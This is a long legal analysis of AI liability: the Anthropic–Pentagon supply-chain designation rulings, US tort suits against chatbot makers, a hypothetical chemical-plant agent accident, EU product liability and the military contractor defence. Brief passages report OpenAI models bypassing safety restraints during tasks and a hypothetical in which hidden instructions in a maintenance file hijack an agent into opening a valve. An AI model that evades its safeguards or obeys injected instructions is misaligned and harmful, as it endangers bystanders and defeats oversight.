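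The second ground was due process. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to hear from a company before publicly calling it a danger and barring it from contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have changed the result, because Anthropic could easily have dispelled Michael's main fear, that it might disable Claude during an operation. She relied partly on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit faulted the Pentagon for labelling a firm a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond.

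Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as covering hidden attacks by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government argued that a company so hostile might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support this, and pointed out that many software suppliers could hide something in an update. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if stubbornness over contract terms made a company an adversary.

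The procedure was faulty too. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the task, but did not claim that anyone had changed the regulation. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available without discussing any, and his six identical letters to Congress left out the discussion the statute requires. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

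Her last main ground was that the designation was arbitrary because the official reasons did not match the evidence. Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. His reasons then changed. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for defensive cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want help from a suspected saboteur.

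The government won some claims. Lin rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, because Anthropic had supported it with only passing references to statutes and to Congress's control of spending. Five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on the claim that they had imposed unlawful sanctions, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. A few others, such as the Social Security Administration, had done nothing and won on every claim. Lin also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

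### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April its three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk) against having a court manage how the military gets AI during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute.

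Most of the case depended on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA, gives the majority's definitions. To "manipulate" a product means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a supplier presents a risk if it arranges its product so that the Pentagon can't use it for certain purposes. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

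Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber". Katsas also called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail (quoted in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

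The majority was right that a developer keeps some influence through its updates. But in Lin's court the government gave no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests of each new version were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao used the same phrase at the hearing in May. Opacity is a good reason to be cautious about all models, but it doesn't justify excluding only Anthropic. To justify that, the Pentagon had to rely on the contract terms or its loss of trust in the company.

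The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly. It held that Hegseth did not have to look for milder measures case by case, because he could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. It also found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process, because the need for speed allowed it to hear Anthropic afterwards. The weakness in this reasoning is that the later hearing was before Hegseth, who had announced in February that his decision was final.

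The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy. The timing somewhat supports this finding, since Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing its military work. However, Michael's memorandum, on which the Pentagon's case largely rested, lists the company's conduct in the press among the factors that raised the risk.

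Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She read the word in light of the verbs before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

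Henderson, who also drew on the legislative history, has a more natural reading of the 2018 law than the majority. The majority has some support in the differences between the statutes, since the 2018 law does not require an adversary and "maliciously" modifies only one item in its list. But the other items describe attacks, and a contract clause that both sides can read before signing doesn't obviously belong among them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

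### What a contractor may still do with Claude

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders under separate statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not control its own review under the 2018 law. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, though both had read Michael's memorandum. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

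Suppose a company makes radar software for the Air Force and scheduling software for hospitals. Lin's ruling lets it keep using Claude for its hospital work without fear of Hegseth's boycott, and offer products containing Claude to civilian agencies. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can't build Claude into the radar software.

It is less clear whether the company's engineers may use Claude to write the radar code if the finished product does not include the model. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the designation would not stop a contractor from doing this under a general licence, but that the Pentagon could still forbid it by other means. But that assurance was about the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since struck down. The surviving designation rests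 on the 2018 law, and the chief information officer's order applies to all contracts with the defence industry.

Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider giving up Claude altogether. If many cautious companies do give it up, Anthropic could lose some of the business that Hegseth's unlawful boycott was meant to take away.

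### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

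The full court had not announced a decision when Lawfare discussed the question on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict over motive give the full court further reasons to take this one.

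The government had appealed Lin's temporary order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the request of both sides, that court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final decision in August. WIRED expects both disputes to continue for years.

### What other suppliers can learn from it

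Anthropic told Lin that, unless she blocked the government's measures, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had told the company they had doubts about continuing to work with it. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then, so their full effect was unknown.

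Other companies were also alarmed. Trade associations told the courts that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had no clear guidance on how to handle work already done with Anthropic's tools. They said some members might have to redesign the products they sold to the government. Members also feared that the same could happen to them without any findings or process. CCIA, one of the associations, argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing American suppliers. Its members have an interest in this argument because they sell to the government on their own terms, but Henderson reached much the same conclusion.

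The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says the company can't reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

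This is a good argument for refusing to buy Claude, which Lin's ruling allows. It can also support excluding Claude from other companies' military products, since restrictions on the model would still affect the Pentagon if a contractor used it in its software. Lin thought the ordinary rules on subcontractors could deal with this, while the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth choose the quicker solution. But Thayer's argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon had to call the company a national security risk, or why a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

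The majority's definition could in principle cover many other suppliers' products, because almost every software licence restricts use in some way. The secretary must still find that the risk is significant and that exclusion is necessary, but the majority showed that it will defer heavily to him on such questions. The definition seems to fit OpenAI's safety software even better than Anthropic's contract terms, because the software can actually block a request.

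A supplier can reduce its exposure by settling its limits before the military depends on its product, or by staying out of military work. Once the military is using its model, the supplier has a strong reason to accept any lawful use the Pentagon asks for. A developer that gave in for this reason would have less control over what its model did. If the families in the clinic case sued that developer, it could argue more convincingly that the Pentagon should be held responsible for the strike.

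## How a lawsuit against an AI developer works today

In the plant case, the families can sue the chemical company and the developer together under ordinary state law. No American precedent seems to cover an AI agent that ran industrial machinery. The closest cases concern chatbots, and the table gives the latest reported step in the leading ones.

| Case and court | Alleged harm | Latest reported step |
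|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement | OpenAI won without a trial, May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | Suicide of a 16-year-old | In pretrial proceedings with similar suits |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Judge refused to pause the case, April 2026 |
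| *Gavalas v. Google*, federal court in California | Suicide of a Gemini user | Google asked for dismissal, May 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | False accusations of sexual assault | Defamation claim may proceed, July 2026 |
| Widow's suit against OpenAI, federal court in Florida | Shooting at Florida State University | Widow answered OpenAI's free speech defence, October 2026 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, Florida | Deception about safety, and harm to users | State asked for an injunction, September 2026 |

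Most of the rulings are on motions to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. A plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything, but can usually demand documents through discovery. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge put 13 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one proceeding so that they could share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

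*Lyons* is going ahead separately. The judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, a ruling advertised by Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the case. He decided only that a federal court need not wait for the state case over the mother's death (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), and did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

### Duty and breach

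If the families sued in California for negligence, they would probably establish a duty of care, because a developer that markets an agent for industrial plants can foresee that a mistake might hurt people living nearby.

Duty is harder to establish when a user commits a crime, since American law generally doesn't require anyone to control strangers or warn about them. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California's Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't know them the way a therapist knows a patient,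 but a court may be readier to find a duty once the company has been told about a particular person. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for about three weeks, after his former girlfriend had sued (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order did not settle what OpenAI owed her.

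Breach depends on what precautions a reasonable company would have taken. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a mechanical interlock that keeps the valve shut costs $50,000 a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the disaster. If each of the 120 deaths counts as a loss of $5 million, L is $600 million and P × L is $600,000 a year. The interlock costs a twelfth of that, so the chemical company was careless not to install one.

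The same calculation is harder to make for the developer. The families have to name something it should have done, such as testing the agent on simulated valves, and show roughly how much this would have reduced the risk, but nobody has reliable figures. The developer might argue that none of its rivals runs such tests, but that is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, though few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

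Developers can win on breach. In *Walters*, the court found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements showed that it had not been negligent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The developer of the plant's agent would try to show similar efforts, and the families would cite anything it had published about agents that misbehaved. Florida has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the state's motion details cases, disclosed by OpenAI, in which its models bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks. A developer with that record would struggle to explain why it let an agent operate valves without human approval. The families would probably get the question of breach to a jury, but might not win.

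### Causation through the chemical company

The families must then show that the precaution would have prevented the deaths. If they blame the lack of tests, they need evidence that tests would have exposed this fault. That may be hard because a model can respond differently to the same input and the error may not recur. Complete logs of the sensor readings and the agent's commands would help a great deal, and the chemical company probably has them.

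The developer would blame the chemical company for leaving out the interlock. But another party's foreseeable carelessness doesn't normally free the first wrongdoer from liability, and a company that sells agents to factories can expect some factories to skip safety measures. The defence would be much stronger if the developer had told the customer in writing never to connect the agent to a valve without an interlock.

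The developer could also use the component parts doctrine, under which the supplier of a sound general-purpose part is not liable merely because the buyer built it into something dangerous. The doctrine fits a developer that sold general access to a model and knew nothing about the plant. It does not protect a supplier whose component was defective, or one that took a substantial part in the integration and so helped cause the final product's defect. If the developer's engineers had spent a month at the plant setting up the agent, the families would have a much better case.

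### Damages

The families can recover for deaths and injuries, but the law does not compensate every loss. After a large gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for lost trade. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover purely economic losses through a negligence claim. A restaurant near the plant that lost its customers but suffered no physical damage would probably lose a negligence suit for the same reason.

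How much the developer pays depends on the state and on how the jury divides the fault. Suppose the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the chemical company, which is bankrupt. It awards the families $200 million for lost income and other economic losses and $400 million for losses such as companionship. California law lets the families collect all the economic damages from the developer, plus 30% of the rest, for a total of $320 million. In Texas, a defendant with no more than half the fault generally owes only its own share, which is $180 million here. The families would bear the remaining $420 million.

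### Whether a model is a product

The families would add a product liability claim, since it might spare them from proving carelessness. That claim requires the model to count as a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms that turned out to be poisonous. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because their complaint was about the information in the book. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that failed to work as designed might also be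 a product.

The most important ruling on a chatbot, in *Garcia*, took the same approach. Judge Anne Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article for defendants, says the question remained open. That understates her decision, because she let the product claims go ahead. But a trial judge's early ruling binds no other court, and the settlement means that no appeals court will review it. A California state judge had earlier found that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue.

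Google disputes the distinction in *Gavalas*. It argues that the complaint mentions design but is really about what Gemini wrote, and that courts have consistently rejected such claims to avoid difficult free speech questions (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). The argument has some force in suicide cases, where the alleged harm came about through words, but little in the plant case, where the agent's output was an instruction to a machine and nobody had to read or believe it. The developer's better argument there would be that it provided a service by running the model on its own computers for a business customer, though courts could decide that either way.

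### Design defects and warnings

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often considering whether the manufacturer could have used a safer alternative. California's version of the second test is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

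A model has billions of numerical settings that no engineer chose individually, so the families could hardly identify the faulty one. They would do better to challenge decisions people made about the agent, such as letting it open valves without confirmation or carry on when two sensors disagreed. The complaint in *Raine* takes this approach. It alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the parents can point to a safer alternative that OpenAI had already built.

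Plaintiffs can also compare different versions of a model. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 23-year-old, the plaintiffs say the harm came after ChatGPT was upgraded to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had "skewed" in its responses. OpenAI withdrew the update behind those responses within days, so plaintiffs can argue that a less flattering version was clearly possible.

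A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew about or should have discovered. The people in the town would never have seen a warning, so the developer's duty would be to warn the chemical company. If the developer knew the model was weak at handling industrial controls, a general notice that it makes mistakes might not be enough. A specific instruction that the company ignored would probably defeat this claim and shift most of the blame to the company.

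### The developer's defences

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, if an AI agent opens a valve and causes an accident, its developer can't argue that the agent made the decision on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the failure. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart when a model does something its developer never expected, and courts will have to decide how far the ban reaches.

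**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post usually can't sue Facebook. A model's output is different because the developer's own system composes it, even if it does so in response to a user's prompt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance generative AI companies from the protection at a Senate hearing in 2023, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that year that it might not cover AI output. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes both remarks and notes that Section 230 has not played a central role in the injury suits.

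The question is still open. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts rulings by the federal trial court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it found that a platform might lose the protection if it used AI to enhance or rewrite advertisements. A developer whose model only sorts what others wrote therefore has a better argument for protection than one whose model writes the text. The developer in the plant case has almost no argument, because the families' claim concerns a command to a valve and doesn't depend on publishing.

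Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its chatbot's words were speech and that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred earlier suits over music, films and video games (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026, sets out the argument). Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). She ruled only that the companies had not made their case at that early stage, so Tech Justice Law, which represented the mother, overstates the ruling when it summarises it as a finding that the output is not protected speech. OpenAI faces the same dispute in the Florida State University case, where the widow says it can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Like Section 230, this defence would give the plant's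 developer little protection.

**A third party's crime.** In a variant of the plant case, a sacked employee hides instructions in a maintenance file, and the agent follows them and opens the valve. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not if it is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Security researchers have warned for years that hidden text can hijack AI agents, so the developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. It could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, told Reason that it is "hard to justify" liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them.

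Many of the newest suits depend on whether a user's crime counts as an outside event. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a plan for murdering him. The plaintiff blames OpenAI for putting engagement ahead of safety. If a court accepts that account, the user's crime looks less like an outside event, because the product would have helped cause it.

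**Terms of service.** In *Walters*, OpenAI pointed out that its terms warned users that ChatGPT was not fully reliable, and that the journalist who had prompted it knew the output was false (Ballard Spahr (2024)). The court agreed that, given such warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. But disclaimers may not always end a defamation case. A Delaware judge has since let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue his claim over false output from Google's Bard, calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal (2026)). In *Raine*, OpenAI argues that the boy broke terms that forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and banned its use for self-harm. The plant's neighbours accepted no terms, so in their case the developer's contract with the chemical company matters mainly for whether the developer can recover its losses from that company.

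### Florida and the other states

State attorneys general can sue without an injured plaintiff. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 for product liability, negligence and violations of the state's law against deceptive trade practices. It is seeking civil penalties and limits on the data OpenAI collects from children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the state can challenge what OpenAI said about safety without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Any penalties would go to the state, not to people who were harmed.

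Florida's case against OpenAI spent part of the summer in federal court. In September a judge returned it to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the request as a bid to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI has a point, since the order would leave its competitors free to keep developing models. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

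Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, and did not deliver it. They also warn of agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count. That count is the closest any of these suits comes to the plant case. Nine state courts may now rule differently on much the same facts.

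### What the suits have revealed

Most of the public evidence comes from victims' chat logs, former employees, the press and the companies' publications. Little has come from documents that a court forced a company to hand over. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued anyway. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

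Published safety documents, such as system cards, have become important evidence for both sides. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. In *Raine*, the parents use OpenAI's system cards to argue that it knew of the risk, and OpenAI uses them to show that it tested carefully and built safeguards (Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*). In an amended complaint, the parents also allege that OpenAI deliberately removed a "suicide guardrail". If they prove that, evidence of careful testing would hurt OpenAI by showing that it understood what it was removing.

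A system card can also be used against the deployer. Business Law Today gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose card reported that it scored slightly lower than its predecessor at avoiding forbidden output, including on self-harm, when the input contained an image. OpenAI called the differences minor and not statistically significant, but a company that put the model into a companion app might still have to explain why it chose that model. If the card for the plant's model reported errors with sensor data, the families would use it to prove that the developer knew about the errors and that the chemical company should have known. The developer would present the card as a warning. A jury would probably care more about what the developer did after finding the errors than about whether it had published them.

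### The European Union

The families would have an easier case in much of Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

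The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to injured people, and it owes them the same amount even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. A developer whose model is a component of someone else's product can be liable alongside that product's maker.

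Manufacturers are still not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, although member states may remove it. The directive also does not define a defective answer from a model, so European courts will have to decide when an error shows that the whole system is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

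A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Without it, national law decides most claims against deployers. The families could use the new product rules against the developer, but would generally have to prove the chemical company's fault under their own country's law. National courts may be willing to fill such gaps. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* discusses a German decision that holds companies liable for their chatbots' errors.

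### Whether existing law is enough

Catherine Sharkey of New York University argued in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that American product liability is well suited to AI, because courts have adapted it to new technologies before and it can place the cost of harm on whoever is best able to prevent it. *Garcia* gives this view some support, since a judge accepted that rules made for physical goods could cover a chatbot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* also describes claims about product design as becoming the dominant pattern in court decisions. The plant case would fit that pattern well because the harm is physical, the developer sold the agent for the job it was doing, and lawyers could name several safer designs.

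Weil, who wants strict liability for frontier development, worries about model failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent. To prove negligence, the injured must show that the developer should have taken some precaution. For these failures there may be no such precaution, and the injured would then get nothing even though the developer chose to run the risk. Design defect claims can also fail if no safer design exists.

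Andrew Selbst of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people who rely on an AI system often can't foresee or detect its particular errors, so a court may find that they acted reasonably and so were not negligent. In the plant case, the missing interlock makes the chemical company look careless. But if the company had installed every safeguard then known, and the developer had run every established test, the families of the 120 dead could lose their negligence claims against both companies. They would then depend on the product liability claim, which American courts have not yet clearly allowed.

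## When the harm happens in military use

In the clinic case, an officer accepts a frontier model's label and orders a strike that kills 120 people abroad. Their families might try to sue the United States, the officer or the model's developer. Suits against the first two would almost certainly fail.

### The government and its officers

Two exceptions to the Federal Tort Claims Act plainly cover the strike, and either would end the suit.

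The first exception is for claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war. Congress need not have declared the war. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the exception applies if the executive deliberately sent US forces into organised hostilities on a significant scale. It applies even when the choice of target was foolish.

The second is for claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied it to every injury suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. So showing that an analyst in Virginia had made the fatal mistake would not help the families.

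A further exception protects "discretionary functions", meaning official judgments about policy, even bad ones. It would probably cover the Pentagon's decision to use a language model for targeting. It might not cover an officer who skipped a check that a binding order required, because the order left no discretion. But that argument wouldn't help the families as long as the other two exceptions applied.

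They can't sue the officer for negligence either. Under a 1988 statute, the United States takes the place of a federal employee sued for negligence on the job. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that this substitution applies even when an exception to the government's liability then defeats the claim.

If American soldiers had been injured in the building, their claims against the government would also have failed, because *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars claims for injuries suffered in the course of military service. All of this is settled law except the exact scope of the discretionary exception. The remaining possible defendant is the developer.

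### Whether the developer built to specification

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. When the case reached Washington, five justices created the government contractor defence. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show that:

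1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the finished product matched them; and
3. the supplier disclosed every danger of using the product that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defence to features that an official considered. Military designs often trade some safety for combat effectiveness, and Congress had kept the government immune from suits over such choices. The Court reasoned that suits against suppliers would reopen the same choices, and that the government would pay for them through higher prices. The third condition is there because a supplier might otherwise hide a risk to keep its contract.

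No statute creates this defence. Justice William Brennan complained in dissent that contractors had asked Congress for protection for years without getting it. *Boyle* has had many critics since. Some find it odd that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion, since he usually distrusted judge-made federal law. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) discusses this inconsistency. The decision is still good law, and it applies to suits by civilians as well as soldiers.

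**Precise specifications.** In an example from *Boyle*, a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and the defence fails because the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. The example is awkward for AI developers because the Pentagon would be buying in much the same way if it took a commercial model within 30 days of its public release, as Hegseth wants.

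A version made for national security work, such as Claude Gov, is less clearly a stock product. The Pentagon may have specified how it runs on classified systems or how often it refuses. But the specification has to cover the feature the families complain about. The Court's other example was an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, so the manufacturer must still include any safety features state law requires. A contract for prototypes that "enhance military decision making" is much closer to the air conditioner order than to the order for Boyle's helicopter, because nobody at the Pentagon specified how the model should tell a clinic from a command post.

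The developer could answer that the Pentagon tested the model before approving it. Lower courts have generally required more than a rubber stamp, so a test that only confirmed that the model ran would help little. The defence would be much stronger if the testers had found that the model confused medical buildings with military ones, and the Pentagon had accepted those errors for the sake of speed. Some courts have treated reordering a product with a known defect as approval of the defect.

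The same difficulty arises with other software-heavy equipment. *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025) discusses the Army's augmented-reality headset, a project worth up to $21.88 billion. The Army meant to judge the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but the product description set no measure of user acceptance. Microsoft built the hardware, and Anduril, a weapons company, took over the contract and the software in 2025. Skubisz-Gonzalez asks whether anyone could have written precise specifications for such a device, and who would be responsible for a fault in how the two companies' work fits together. A targeting system that combines Palantir's software with another firm's model raises the same questions.

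**Conformity.** Suppose the Pentagon requires a model to label at least 95% of the buildings in a test set correctly, and the model scores 96%. The developer would say that the clinic was one of the errors the Pentagon had agreed to accept. The families would reply that the test set contained hardly any clinics, and that a required score sets a level of performance, not a design. It is hard to predict who would win, because *Boyle* concerned a hatch that opened the same way every time, not a product with an accepted error rate.

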